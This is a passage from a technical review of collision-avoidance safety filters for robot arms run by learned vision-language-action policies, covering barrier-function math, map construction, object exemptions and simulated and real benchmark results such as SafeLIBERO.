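The last row is their method for clutter. They solve the equation on both a coarse grid covering the whole workspace and a fine grid around the task. The fine solution has to be zero at the edge of its grid, which would act as a wall where none exists, so the filter uses the larger of the two h values at each point.

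### Covering a whole arm

So far h applies to a single point, but an arm can hit something with its elbow. Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, spread sample points over the arm so that every spot on its surface is less than a distance ε from a sample point. They enlarge every obstacle by ε before solving the equation.

This protects the whole arm because every spot on it is less than ε from some sample point, and the filter keeps each sample point at least ε from every real obstacle. So no spot on the arm can be inside an obstacle.

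Each sample point adds one condition to the quadratic program, and the Jacobian converts it into a condition on the joint speeds. An arm with seven joints and 30 sample points has seven unknowns and 30 conditions, all based on the same h.

In the experiments, covering the Franka arm takes 30 points with a margin of ε = 10 cm and 121 points with ε = 5 cm. With 10 cm on each side, a forearm 12 cm thick needs a gap of about 32 cm, so it could not pass between a carafe and a pan 30 cm apart, but with 5 cm it could. Neither margin lets the gripper touch the mug, so the filter has to exempt the object the robot is supposed to pick up.

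For a robot that moves across a floor, the method in *Layered Safety* (2026) shrinks the free space by the robot's outline, separately for each direction the robot could face.

### How the routes compare

The table compares the four ways to construct h. Near the midline between obstacles, a distance field on an occupancy map behaves like the nearest-point method.

| Source of h | Smoothness | Computing cost | Noise | Moving surfaces |
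|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point | Kinks unless smoothed, and smoothing can overestimate h | Low, and needs no map | One false point counts as an obstacle | As current as the last scan |
| Learned joint distance | Gradient of constant length, but kinks where the nearest point changes | Network queries for the measured points | Needs a margin for network and sensor errors | The controller's margin allows for motion |
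| Distance field on an occupancy map | Kinks midway between obstacles | Map update and distance calculation | Repeated readings filter out stray points | Cells may fill and clear late |
| Poisson function on an occupancy map | Smooth throughout free space | Map update and an equation over the whole grid | As for the map | As for the map, plus solving time |

The Poisson function is smoother, but this is an advantage only if the grid is fine enough and the solution is computed fast enough. A nearest-point barrier can be better on a small computer or with a clean laser scan. None of these studies tested all four methods on the same robot and scene.

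### What the robots did

Bahati and colleagues tested their filter on a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Their map came from a fixed colour camera filming the floor, not from depth data. SAM 2, a Meta model that outlines things in images, separated the obstacles from the free area, and a motion-capture system tracked the robot. Solving the equation took less than a millisecond, but the whole chain updated only about ten times a second.

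The four-legged robot walked to its goal from three starting points and kept h positive, including when people moved a desk chair and a box around it. The humanoid also avoided collisions, but its h briefly fell below zero. It follows velocity commands less accurately, so it kept moving for a moment after the filter reduced its commanded speed. This violated the tracking assumption, and only the margin around the obstacle prevented a collision.

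In the Franka tests by Wilkinson and colleagues, an operator deliberately steered the arm towards boxes and spheres, and the filter kept all sample points clear of them. The arm made more than 25 trips back and forth between two places in under four minutes, so the filter did not make it too slow to be useful. To test moving obstacles, people steered a second arm with a ball attached into the workspace, sometimes by pushing it by hand, and the Franka arm avoided it.

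The map in those moving tests came from the second arm's joint readings rather than camera data, so the tests show that the filter can react within milliseconds when the map is nearly perfect. The banana experiment built its map from real scanners and cameras while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace, and h again stayed positive. A positive h means that the arm kept clear of everything in its map, but the map could still have missed objects.

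### When no motion is allowed

If all surfaces are stationary and h is positive, the arm can always stand still, because zero velocity leaves h unchanged and the condition permits that. When surfaces are moving, standing still may violate the condition, and sometimes every other command does too. Suppose two surfaces approach the arm from opposite sides, each at 0.5 m/s and 0.10 m away. The condition requires the arm to move right at 0.3 m/s or more because of the left surface, and left at 0.3 m/s or more because of the right surface. No command satisfies both requirements, so the quadratic program has no solution.

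As Wilkinson and colleagues argue, a single h for the whole scene avoids the conflicts that arise when each obstacle has its own barrier, but sample points on opposite sides of a link can still require opposite motions. In their tests, the program sometimes had no solution once ε reached 20 cm, because the enlarged obstacles left too little room in the workspace.

A common workaround lets the program violate a condition for a large penalty. The program then always returns an answer, but the guarantee no longer holds. Wilkinson and colleagues allow this only for the condition that pulls the gripper towards its target. The safety conditions stay strict, so when they conflict with the task, the program relaxes the pull towards the target.

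The arm's base is bolted down, so it can't move away from something that approaches it. The rest of the arm can retreat, but its speed and reach are limited. If the cat runs at the arm at 5 m/s and α is 2, the arm has to start backing away when the cat is 2.5 m away. When the cat is 1 m away, the arm has to retreat at 3 m/s, and it will soon run out of reach. Once no allowed motion remains, only the limits on force and the reaction to contact still protect the cat.

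### Getting stuck

The filter checks only the next instant. If a pan stands directly between the gripper and the mug and the policy keeps commanding a straight line, the filter cancels more and more of the forward motion until the arm stops in front of the pan. The arm would have to deviate from the command for a while to go around, and the smallest possible correction never does that. Bahati and colleagues describe such deadlocks as a basic limitation of all filters that do not look ahead.

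Several methods address deadlocks. Dai and colleagues check hundreds of straight paths in different directions twice a second and steer along a suitable one. *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025) builds the Poisson function into a controller that plans several steps ahead. Bahati and colleagues found in simulation that giving obstacles different slopes in h can also prevent deadlocks, because the robot then slides towards the side with the weaker push. The software has to tell the obstacles apart to do this, but it doesn't have to classify them.

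A stuck arm does no harm in itself, but it can be dangerous if it is holding a pan of hot oil over the edge of a counter.

### Old measurements

The theorem applies to a filter that acts continuously. A real filter acts at intervals, but this alone causes little trouble. If α is 2 and the filter updates 100 times a second, an arm approaching a stationary wall at the highest allowed speed covers 2 percent of the remaining gap in each step. It could reach the wall within one step only if α times the interval were 1 or more.

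The age of the map matters more. In the banana experiment, the filter ran 150 times a second but received a new h only 40 times a second. The arm's position was always current, but the obstacle data could be 25 milliseconds old, plus the sensor delay. In 25 milliseconds, a person's hand at 0.5 m/s moves about 1 cm, and a cat running at 5 m/s moves 12.5 cm.

The filter also needs ∂h/∂t, which describes how the surfaces move. Bahati and colleagues estimate it by subtracting the previous h from the current one and dividing by the time between them. On a grid, this estimate can be very uneven. The Franka tests used 2 cm cells and 100 updates a second, so a surface moving at 0.5 m/s travels 5 mm between updates. On the grid, it stays in the same cell for several updates and then jumps 2 cm, so its estimated speed is zero and then briefly 2 m/s. At a distance of 0.10 m, the filter would allow the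 arm to approach at 0.2 m/s most of the time and then abruptly require it to retreat at 1.8 m/s. Averaging over several updates removes the jumps but adds delay.

Eckhoff, Knobbe and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Connecting Control to Perception*, criticized barrier functions partly for such discontinuities. When a camera system supplies distances 30 times a second to an arm controlled 1,000 times a second, the arm uses the same distance for about 33 cycles, and then the value jumps. They also doubted that a program such as the one above could finish within a millisecond, so they used a potential field instead, where a virtual force pushes the arm away from obstacles. A potential field always gives an answer, but without a proof of safety.

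Computers have since narrowed the speed gap. The quadratic program took 3 milliseconds on average in the Franka tests, and between 0.6 and 1.4 milliseconds in the timing runs for the banana experiment, with 679 sample points. The filters still don't run at 1,000 cycles a second, but they send velocities to the arm's own controller, which does.

### Errors in h and the margin for them

Sensor noise, delay and inaccurate joint readings all make h slightly wrong. To allow for this, Wilkinson and colleagues tighten the condition:

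ḣ ≥ −α·h + ε₀·‖∇h‖²

The positive constant ε₀ sets the size of the margin. If h is the distance to a wall, the gradient has length 1 and the margin equals ε₀. With ε₀ = 0.05 m/s and α = 2, the arm may approach at 0.15 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s when it is 10 cm from the wall, and it stops 2.5 cm away. The margin also allows for an arm that follows its commands poorly, as long as it never moves towards the wall more than 0.05 m/s faster than commanded.

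The margin also grows with the steepness of h. A Poisson function is steepest near surfaces and its slope falls to zero between them, so the margin is largest near surfaces, where an error would matter most, and the filter barely restricts motion in open space.

Such a margin works when the map shows a surface slightly out of place. It does not keep the robot away from the glass carafe if the depth sensors measured the wall behind it and the map shows free space where the carafe stands.

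## Do such filters make learned policies collide less?

In simulation they do, and most filters that researchers have added to a VLA cut its collisions by more than half. The share of tasks that the robot completes without a collision rises less, because an arm that steers around an obstacle often fails to finish the task. Most of this evidence comes from one simulated benchmark, SafeLIBERO.

### What SafeLIBERO measures

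Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO to test their own filter, AEGIS, which implements a general design they call VLSA. They started from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects on instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate". The original tasks have little in the arm's way. They chose 16 of these tasks and added everyday objects, such as a wine bottle, as obstacles. At Level I the obstacle is near the object the arm has to pick up, and at Level II it blocks the arm's path. This makes 32 scenarios, each with 50 episodes in which the objects' positions vary, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

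The tasks come in four suites. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the object to pick up, Goal varies the instruction, and Long chains several steps together. Researchers report three rates: collision avoidance (the share of episodes without a collision), task success (the share in which the robot completes the task), and safe success (the share in which it completes the task without a collision). A collision does not end the episode, so the robot can knock over a bottle and still complete the task.

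The usual test policy is π0.5, the VLA from Physical Intelligence that also drove the arm in the banana experiment. In Hu and colleagues' tests, π0.5 without a filter completed 57.8 percent of the tasks but avoided collisions in only 17.1 percent of episodes. Collisions also cause tasks to fail, because a fallen obstacle can hide the object that the arm has to find. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports one Level I scenario of the Object suite in which π0.5 hit the obstacle in all 50 episodes and never completed the task.

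The problem exists even without added obstacles, though they make it worse. On the standard LIBERO tasks, *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reports 96.6 percent task success for π0.5 but a safety score of only 77.6 percent.

### Filters that pick out the obstacle

At the start of each episode, AEGIS uses a vision-language model to name one obstacle, based on the instruction and a camera image. An open-vocabulary detector then finds that object in the image, and depth data from two views supply its surface points. The software discards the farthest 20 percent of the points as likely errors and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the main cluster that remains. From then on, a barrier function keeps a second ellipsoid, fixed around the gripper, away from the obstacle. The correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step.

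AEGIS raised collision avoidance from 17.1 to 68.9 percent and task success from 57.8 to 67.5 percent. Hu and colleagues trace the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors: the vision-language model named the wrong object, the detector put it in the wrong place, or the software discarded so many points that the ellipsoid was too small. In others, a part of the arm behind the gripper hit something, because AEGIS covers only the gripper.

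Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, present KNOWS, a filter that does not need the target object's name. It uses the attention weights inside the VLA, which measure how strongly each planned action draws on each part of the camera image. One set of weights in π0.5, which they found by recording all the weights during four trial episodes, reliably pointed to the object the arm was about to handle. KNOWS treats the object with the most attention as the target and every other object as an obstacle. If no object clearly leads, it treats everything as an obstacle.

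KNOWS still needs a model that outlines the objects, and Park and colleagues fine-tuned one to segment the movable objects. If the model misses an object, that object has no ellipsoid, so the filter does not avoid it.

KNOWS updates the positions at every step, so it can follow moving obstacles. Park and colleagues added a Level III to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the episode. They compared KNOWS with a simple filter modelled on AEGIS. The simple filter received the obstacle's true outline at the start and never updated it. Averaged over the four suites, the collision rates were as follows.

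| Obstacles | No filter | Outline fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still (Levels I and II) | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Moving (Level III) | 76% | 71% | 27% |

The fixed outline gave slightly better protection than KNOWS as long as nothing moved, and almost none once the obstacle did.

### A filter that avoids everything on the map

VLPSA, the filter from the banana experiment, uses a Poisson barrier to keep the whole arm away from every occupied cell of the map, without singling out an obstacle. The only exceptions are objects that the task requires the robot to touch. Wilkinson and colleagues tested VLPSA on SafeLIBERO alongside a re-run of AEGIS. The last column of the table is calculated from the others by subtraction.

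| Filter | Task success | Collision avoidance | Safe success | No collision, but task failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| AEGIS, re-run | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% | 18.6% |
| VLPSA | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% | 39.1% |

With VLPSA, the arm collided in 8.8 percent of episodes, about a third of the 27.0 percent with AEGIS. Safe success was practically the same, given a margin of error of 2.4 points on each figure. VLPSA mostly turned collisions into episodes in which the arm neither did damage nor finished the task. AEGIS completed more tasks, so someone clearing away plastic cups might prefer it, but near a pan of hot oil, avoiding 18 collisions per 100 attempts matters far more than completing a few extra tasks.

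The averages also hide large differences between the suites. Each cell below gives task success, collision avoidance and safe success, in percent.

| Suite | No filter | AEGIS, re-run | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 57.8 / 20.8 / 19.2 | 73.8 / 70.5 / 59.8 | 72.2 / 89.8 / 66.5 |
| Goal | 49.8 / 27.8 / 20.0 | 85.2 / 88.2 / 76.8 | 57.8 / 86.8 / 53.2 |
| Object | 49.5 / 26.8 / 20.8 | 68.2 / 73.5 / 55.0 | 39.0 / 94.2 / 38.2 |
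| Long | 39.5 / 17.0 / 13.2 | 45.0 / 59.8 / 26.0 | 53.0 / 94.0 / 50.2 |

On the Long tasks, VLPSA's safe success was nearly double that of AEGIS. On the Goal tasks, VLPSA avoided no more collisions than AEGIS and completed far fewer tasks.

### Why filtered policies fail at their tasks

In the Object suite, VLPSA lowered task success from 49.5 percent without a filter to 39.0 percent. Most of the unfiltered policy's successes there involved a collision, and VLPSA removed nearly all of those successes. It also caused new failures. Wilkinson and colleagues describe episodes in which the filter pushed the arm off its path and the policy then reached for the wrong object, which the filter would not let it touch, so the arm got stuck. AEGIS guards only one object and would usually not have blocked the arm at that point, which may be why it lowered success less. In other episodes the arm was already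 holding something and needed a long detour, which a filter that checks only the next instant cannot plan.

Hu and colleagues found that their filter sometimes lifted the gripper to heights that rarely occur in the training data, where the policy behaved erratically. One remedy, used in *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), is to train the policy on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths, so that it can continue after a filter has moved the arm.

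English and colleagues instead correct the action chunk while the policy is still generating it. π0.5 starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk in ten steps. At each step, their method predicts where the gripper would go over the next ten actions and makes the smallest change that keeps the whole path clear. The remaining steps adapt the rest of the chunk to that change. Collision avoidance reached 82.8 percent and task success 81.6 percent. On the Long tasks, where corrections accumulate, success was 76.8 percent, compared with 43.8 percent for AEGIS.

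Part of that lead may come from better information. English and colleagues took the obstacles' exact positions from the simulator, while their figures for AEGIS match those that Hu and colleagues published for a version that had to find the obstacles with cameras. English and colleagues' method also did worse than AEGIS in some scenarios. In one Object scenario it avoided collisions in 46 percent of episodes, compared with 78 percent for AEGIS, probably because a simplified shape underestimated the space needed.

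A filter can prevent many violations and still leave a weak policy failing most of its tasks. *CarryOn* (2026) tested its own geometric checks on *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), another simulated benchmark, whose tasks include keeping clear of a hand. The checks lowered the share of episodes with a violation from 69.3 to 26.1 percent for a policy called VLAct, and an adapted version of AEGIS lowered it to 44.8 percent. The share of tasks that VLAct completed without a violation rose only from 4.3 to 13.9 percent.

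### The object in the gripper

A filter that guards only the arm can let a mug in the gripper hit the carafe, because the mug sticks out beyond the arm. When the VLPSA arm grasps an object, the software therefore puts a box around it, enlarges the box by the distance the object might slip, and cuts away the parts that the sensors show to be empty. It spreads sample points over the rest and treats them as part of the arm's last link. The object is still resting on the table, so the barrier value is not yet positive, and the barrier condition moves the object away from the surface. The guarantee holds as long as the object does not slip out of the box.

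When Wilkinson and colleagues ran VLPSA without these extra points, collision avoidance fell from 91.2 to 76.7 percent overall and from 94.0 to 69.0 percent on the Long tasks. Safe success fell from 52.1 to 38.0 percent, far below AEGIS. Guarding the held object therefore accounts for 14.5 of the 18.2 points by which VLPSA beat AEGIS at avoiding collisions. This weakens the comparison with AEGIS as evidence about naming obstacles, because a filter that names its obstacle could guard the held object too. *WBAG* (2026) describes another filter for existing VLAs that adds the grasped object to the shape it protects.

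The size of the map's cells also affects how much an arm can do in clutter. VLPSA marks a coarse cell as occupied if any part of it contains a surface, so each obstacle can appear almost one cell larger on every side. Before the filter adds its margin, a 10 cm gap between a carafe and a pan can shrink to about 4 cm with 3 cm cells, but stays at least 8 cm wide with 1 cm cells.

In the earlier timing table, nesting a 1 cm grid inside a 3 cm one cut the update from 262 to 8.5 milliseconds. About a third of that saving came from solving Poisson's equation for fewer cells, which took 5 milliseconds instead of 92, and the rest came from other processing. Solving the full 1 cm grid took 27 times as long as solving the 3 cm grid, in line with the number of cells. The nested grids double the number of safety conditions to 1,358, but the quadratic program still takes only 1.35 milliseconds. The fine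 grid covers a cube 50 cm wide, and outside it the arm has to keep the larger distance. Wilkinson and colleagues used the nested grids on the real robot, so the SafeLIBERO results probably do not test them.

### Moving hazards and a real arm

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS to moving obstacles. A vision-language model still identifies one hazard at the start. The software then uses optical flow, which follows patches of the image from frame to frame, to move the hazard's ellipsoid without recognizing the object again. Five ellipsoids protect the gripper, wrist and forearm.

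The simulated hazards stood still, circled, shuttled back and forth, or moved away by 5, 15 or 30 cm. Each of these six conditions had 624 episodes. On average, the shield lowered the collision rate from 65.62 to 27.27 percent and raised safe success from 29.35 to 50.43 percent. Task success hardly changed (62.93 and 61.38 percent). AEGIS collided in 35.74 percent of the same episodes.

In separate tests, collisions fell when the filter guarded more of the arm and when it had better information about a moving hazard. With still hazards, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper cut the collision rate from 31.31 to 25.19 percent. When the hazard moved 30 cm away, the arm collided in 30.29 percent of episodes if the software kept the hazard's original position, in 22.44 percent with optical flow, and in 18.43 percent with the exact shape and motion. The remaining collisions were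 also milder. With still hazards, the unprotected arm displaced the hazard by a median of 148 mm, compared with 33 mm for the arm with five guarded ellipsoids.

The hazards moved at only 5 cm per second, about a thirtieth of a person's walking speed. At that pace, an estimate a quarter of a second old is off by little more than a centimetre, and the arm easily has time to move away.

The shield also stops filtering when its quadratic program has no solution. The robot then carries out the policy's original command and records that it did so. Conflicting conditions are most likely when the arm is close to the hazard, so the protection can disappear when the arm needs it most. KNOWS instead stops the arm when there is no solution. For robots that travel through buildings, *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) uses a depth-based guard that needs no labels. After three vetoes in a row, the guard deliberately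 lets through steps it has flagged as collisions, so that the robot does not get trapped. Neither Agarwal nor *Successful but Unsafe* claims a guarantee for the complete system.

Agarwal also tested the shield on an SO-101, a small low-cost arm. The arm performed four tasks, such as placing a sugar cube in a cup, while a person carried a bottle or a box across its path. It touched the hazard in 11 of 16 episodes without the shield and in 3 of 16 with it. It completed the placement in 13 episodes without the shield and 11 with it. If the shield had no effect and the episodes were independent, a gap in contacts this large would arise by chance in roughly one in 90 such experiments. But the episodes come from only four tasks, and a person can't move the hazard in exactly the same way each time.

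These 32 episodes are the only robot trials with reported counts among the filters compared here. Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on two tasks with a Franka arm and show the outcome in a video. Wilkinson and colleagues' banana experiment covers one cluttered table with and without VLPSA, and one longer run with two completed tasks. Their tests show that the filter can work with real sensors but do not give a collision rate.

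### How far the simulated results can be trusted

The studies used different scoring rules, so small differences between their results mean little. The table gives each study's figures for stationary obstacles before and after adding a filter.

| Study | What the filter avoids | Collision avoidance | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | One object, named at the start | 17% → 69% | 58% → 68% |
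| Agarwal | One object, named at the start | 17% → 73% | 60% → 60% |
| Park and colleagues | Every outlined object except the target | 18% → 73% | 56% → 69% |
| English and colleagues | Obstacles at positions supplied by the simulator | 19% → 83% | 51% → 82% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Every occupied cell except the target | 23% → 91% | 49% → 56% |

In all five studies, the unprotected policy avoided collisions in about a fifth of episodes. Three research groups measured similar avoidance rates with AEGIS, at 69, 69 and 73 percent. The large gains are therefore unlikely to result from one laboratory's setup.

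The definition of a collision matters more when collision rates are low. SafeLIBERO originally counted a collision whenever the obstacle moved more than 1 mm. Wilkinson and colleagues instead examined every contact in the MuJoCo physics simulator. MuJoCo calculates contacts with simplified shapes that can be larger than the visible objects, so it can register a contact while a gap is still visible. The researchers discarded such contacts, which made up 11 percent of the unprotected policy's collisions but 59 percent of VLPSA's. If those shares refer to episodes, keeping these contacts would have raised VLPSA's collision rate from 8.8 to about 21 percent and the unprotected policy's to about 86 percent. Wilkinson and colleagues report that all the clear differences between the methods remain under the original 1 mm rule.

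Agarwal kept the 1 mm rule and also counted actual contacts between the robot and the hazard. The shield lowered the contact rate from 53.85 to 13.17 percent. This count can be too low because it misses cases where the mug in the gripper pushes the bottle but the robot itself never touches it.

Perfect information from the simulator makes some of the filters look better than they are. Wilkinson and colleagues gave AEGIS the correct name of the obstacle to avoid running the vision-language model. They also ran every method 100 times a second, compared with 20 in the original tests, and slightly changed the rules for task success. Their simulated depth data had no noise, which probably helps VLPSA most, because it relies on the map for everything it avoids.

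### Obstacles that a filter cannot name

None of these experiments deliberately used obstacles that a naming filter could not name. SafeLIBERO's obstacles are everyday objects, and the prompts for AEGIS and for Agarwal's shield can include a list of candidate names. The only direct comparison between AEGIS and VLPSA used the true labels, which ruled out naming errors.

Agarwal's study comes closest to such a test. In the condition where the hazard moved 30 cm, the collision rate was 22.44 percent whether the detector received a corrected description or the vision-language model's own. In 6 of the 624 episodes, the model produced a plausible but wrong description, and the shield guarded a different object. In one trial in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), the vision-language model listed a trash can and a table but left out a wet floor sign that was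 visible in its image, so the robot had no rule about the sign. The other four trials of that task went well.

Naming an obstacle correctly doesn't ensure that the robot avoids it either. In a SafeLIBERO scene described in *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), an AI agent mentioned the wine bottle in its reasoning and then planned the shortest path, which went through the bottle. The arm avoided the bottle when separate software checked every route before the arm moved.

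AEGIS's safe success rate of 54.4 percent would fall below VLPSA's 52.1 percent if AEGIS misnamed the obstacle in more than about 6 percent of episodes. This rough estimate assumes that an arm with a misnamed obstacle does as badly as an arm with no filter, so that each percent of episodes with a wrong name costs 0.36 points of safe success. Agarwal's error rate of 1 percent is well below that threshold, but it comes from familiar objects. The detectors described at the beginning missed everything in 27 to 59 percent of images chosen for their unfamiliar contents, so the error rate in a kitchen with a trailing cable and a cat could easily exceed 6 percent. The error rate could be measured directly by replacing SafeLIBERO's wine bottle with an unfamiliar object of the same size and letting AEGIS use its own vision-language model.

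## Where does recognition come back in?

A filter that keeps an arm away from every measured surface also keeps it from picking up a mug. To allow contact, the robot needs an exempted region, a part of the map that the filter ignores. In most recent filters for learned policies, a model that recognizes objects determines where that region is.

### The argument over barriers blind to meaning

Hu and colleagues object that purely geometric barriers treat objects the robot needs as obstacles and keep the same margin around a sponge as around a pan of hot oil. AEGIS therefore lets the arm touch everything except the one obstacle that its model identifies.

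Wilkinson and colleagues answer the charge of excessive caution by pointing to their Franka arm's quick trips back and forth, but that arm only moved through free space and never had to touch anything. Their later filter, VLPSA, handles necessary contact better by adding an object detector and clearing the map around the object to pick up and the place to put it down. In simulation, it completed more tasks than the unfiltered policy but fewer than AEGIS. VLPSA still doesn't account for how dangerous each object is, since it keeps the same distance from the sponge and the oil.

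Other filters fall between these two. They differ most in how they treat something that no model recognizes, such as the charging cable.

| Filter | What the arm may touch | What determines it | The unrecognized cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Everything except one obstacle | A vision-language model names the obstacle | Unguarded |
| KNOWS | One object at a time | The policy's attention | Unguarded if the segmentation model misses it |
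| *WBAG* | Target, goal and supporting object | Their roles in the task, plus image masks | Unguarded if it gets no mask |
| *CarryOn* | Target, destination and a patch of the surface under the target | A vision-language model reads the instruction, and a second model outlines the objects | Guarded |
| VLPSA | Whatever lies in the boxes around the target and the placing spot | An object detector, given the names in the task | Guarded |

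AEGIS, KNOWS and *WBAG* protect an object only if a model has identified it, whereas *CarryOn* and VLPSA protect objects by default, except those a model identifies as part of the task. With *CarryOn* and VLPSA, the cable therefore remains an obstacle as long as the depth sensors detect it.

### The mug and the place to put it

In the banana experiment, the detector YOLO drew boxes around the banana and the bowl, and the software cleared the map inside them. If YOLO had missed the banana, the arm would have stopped short of it and failed the task without harming anything. If YOLO labels the carafe a mug, the arm can't reach the real mug and can knock over the carafe on the way, because the filter no longer counts the carafe as an obstacle.

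A box that is too large does the most damage, because the arm carries on as normal. Suppose a mug is 8 cm across and the block cleared around it is 12 cm square and 10 cm high. Each corner of the block has room for something about 3.7 cm wide, such as a cat's paw. At the map's 1 cm resolution, the block contains 1,440 of 3.4 million cells, or 0.04 percent of the workspace, but the hand is heading for those cells and the fingers close there. The forearm loses protection there too, because all sample points on the arm use the same map.

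The filter may protect the carafe better than the paw. If the box cuts 2 cm off the carafe's near side and the software then enlarges the remaining obstacles by 2 cm, the rest of the carafe grows back to about where the glass begins, and the filter stops the fingers there. A paw wholly inside the box leaves nothing to enlarge, so the filter does not slow the fingers.

An error in a naming filter affects a larger area than an oversized box does. If AEGIS's model names the pan instead of the carafe, the carafe has no protection anywhere until the task ends. With an oversized box, the filter still blocks an arm that swings at the carafe from outside the box. But a misnamed obstacle may lie well off the robot's route, while the hand enters the cleared box in every successful attempt. In Agarwal's few episodes with a misnamed hazard, the wrong phrase was always the same, and the error did not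 show in the average collision rate. Wilkinson and colleagues did not test a wrong or oversized box, and it is unknown which error does more harm in practice.

To identify the target, KNOWS adds up the policy's attention on each object over recent camera frames and divides by the object's area in the image, so that a large or near object doesn't score higher merely because it fills more of the picture. But a mistake by the policy can then exempt the wrong object. If the policy reaches for the carafe instead of the mug, its attention probably moves to the carafe, and the carafe loses its protection just as the hand arrives. VLPSA takes the target from the task description, so its filter would block that reach.

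Park and colleagues recorded attention in 80 episodes without using it to steer the filter. Given a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure, attention on the correct object early in the episode was higher in the success 89 percent of the time. Attention-based exemptions are therefore probably least reliable in episodes that are already going wrong.

Benchmark scores mostly don't measure harm to exempted objects. Park and colleagues count a collision only when the robot touches something other than the target. *WBAG* reports that 97.38 percent of episodes were safe, but it monitors only objects that play no part in the task. By that measure, an arm could crush the mug or shove the plate under it and still be scored as safe.

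### The object in the hand

Before the filter can treat the mug as part of the robot, the software must detect the grasp. *WBAG* detects a grasp when the gripper has been closed near the target for several control steps in a row, and *CarryOn* uses the measured gripper width and the last gripper command. None of these signals shows what is between the fingers. A gripper that has closed on both the mug's handle and the cat's paw gives much the same readings as one that holds only the handle.

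The software also needs a measure of how much space the held object takes up. VLPSA again gets this from a YOLO box, which it enlarges to allow for slipping and trims where the sensors detect empty space. The software uses the resulting shape to keep the object from hitting things and to avoid mapping it as an obstacle.

If the shape representing a held pan is too small, the handle may stick out of it. The handle then has no protection, and the sensors record it as an obstacle that moves with the hand. The arm tries to avoid its own load, a failure that Wilkinson and colleagues call "catastrophic self-evasion".

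If the shape is too large, it also covers nearby objects. Allowing 3 cm for slipping turns the 12 cm block into one 18 cm square and 16 cm high, with 3.6 times the volume. The software removes only empty space from the block, so a carafe standing inside it when the hand grasps the mug counts as part of the mug. This error ends when the hand lifts away and the sensors see the carafe again. But a cable hooked over the mug's handle moves with the hand, so the part near the handle stays hidden from the filter for as long as the robot holds the mug.

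The guarantee also has a gap at the moment of grasping. *WBAG* proves safety separately for the empty hand and the loaded hand. A position that is safe for the empty hand can become unsafe once the hand grasps the pan, because the pan may already be too close to the carafe. The guarantee applies again only if the loaded arm starts from a safe position. The method also assumes that, after a brief correction, the object does not move in the hand, so if it slips later, the protected shape will be in the wrong place.

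### The robot's own body

Self-masking, the step that deletes the arm's own readings from the depth data, needs no object recognition. The software calculates where the arm is from its joint angles and a model of its shape, and assumes that every reading within a set margin of that position comes from the arm.

*Multi 3D Camera Mapping for Predictive and Reflexive Robot Manipulator Trajectory Estimation* (2016) encloses each link in a cylinder 5 mm larger than the link and deletes every point inside. Such a small margin works only if the cameras are calibrated very accurately. If a camera 1.5 m away is misaligned by half a degree, its points shift by 1.3 cm and land outside the cylinder. *FlowBotHD* (2024), on a robot that opens doors and similar objects, reports that its masking software assumes perfect calibration and that points from the robot occasionally stayed in the scene. A barrier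 filter would treat these points as an obstacle already touching the arm and might find no permitted motion.

VLPSA adds a 2 cm margin to the spacing radius of its sample points. With a radius of 2 cm, the software discards readings up to 4 cm from a sample point, enough to hide a cat's whole paw. This mask is harmless only while obstacles stay out of that zone, and a cat that jumps onto the robot's forearm can enter it.

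The shape of the mask matters as well as its width. *A real-time RGB-D perception pipeline for autonomous impact hammers in mining* (2026) describes a system that masks the machine in the depth image, and notes that the system then can't perceive any object on a camera ray that passes through the robot's body. A paw resting on top of the forearm would be masked along with the forearm, even if the camera could see it. VLPSA limits the problem by masking each sensor separately, so a second sensor with a different view can still record the paw.

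Sensors mounted on the arm let the software compare distances along each ray. *Generating Whole-Body Avoidance Motion through Localized Proximity Sensing* (2024) describes a method that calculates where a sensor's ray would hit another part of the robot and discards the reading only if the measured point lies within a set distance of that spot. The method therefore keeps the reading from a paw well in front of that part.

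### The counter underneath

The mug stands on the counter, so fingers that reach for its base come within millimetres of a large surface. Some systems delete the surface from the data. *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a filter for remotely controlled arms whose software crops the point cloud at the edges of the workspace and at the tabletop. This requires the height of the table but no label. The cut has to be slightly above the surface to allow for noise. A cut 1 cm above it also removes a charging cable 4 mm thick and a knife lying flat.

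Deleting the counter from the data also removes it as an obstacle, so nothing stops the arm from hitting it. *FlowBotHD* crops the table out of its data and then adds the tabletop back by hand as a box that the motion planner avoids, which works as long as nobody moves the table.

*WBAG* removes the whole supporting object, such as a counter, from its list of obstacles, so no condition stops the robot's elbow or the mug in its hand from hitting that object. *CarryOn* exempts only a patch directly beneath the target, which it finds from the local geometry, and still treats the rest of the counter as an obstacle.

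### Smaller and shorter exemptions

*CarryOn* also replaces boxes with masks that follow an object's outline, which would keep the paw beside the mug out of the exemption. It keeps separate obstacle lists for the gripper and the object it carries, so permission for one to touch something doesn't automatically extend to the other. These refinements take time. The perception step took 171 milliseconds on average, compared with 21 for the geometric check. A cat running at 5 m/s covers 85 cm in 171 milliseconds.

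Masks can also be wrong. If the search by name finds no target, the software can use a vision-language model to pick a spot in the image and then outline whatever is there. A failed search can therefore lead to a wrong exemption, whereas VLPSA would leave the map unchanged. A tight mask also doesn't help when objects are crowded together. The shield blocks any movement that would bring the gripper within 6.67 cm of an obstacle, so if a carafe stood 5 cm from the mug's handle, the arm would back away and never grasp the handle.

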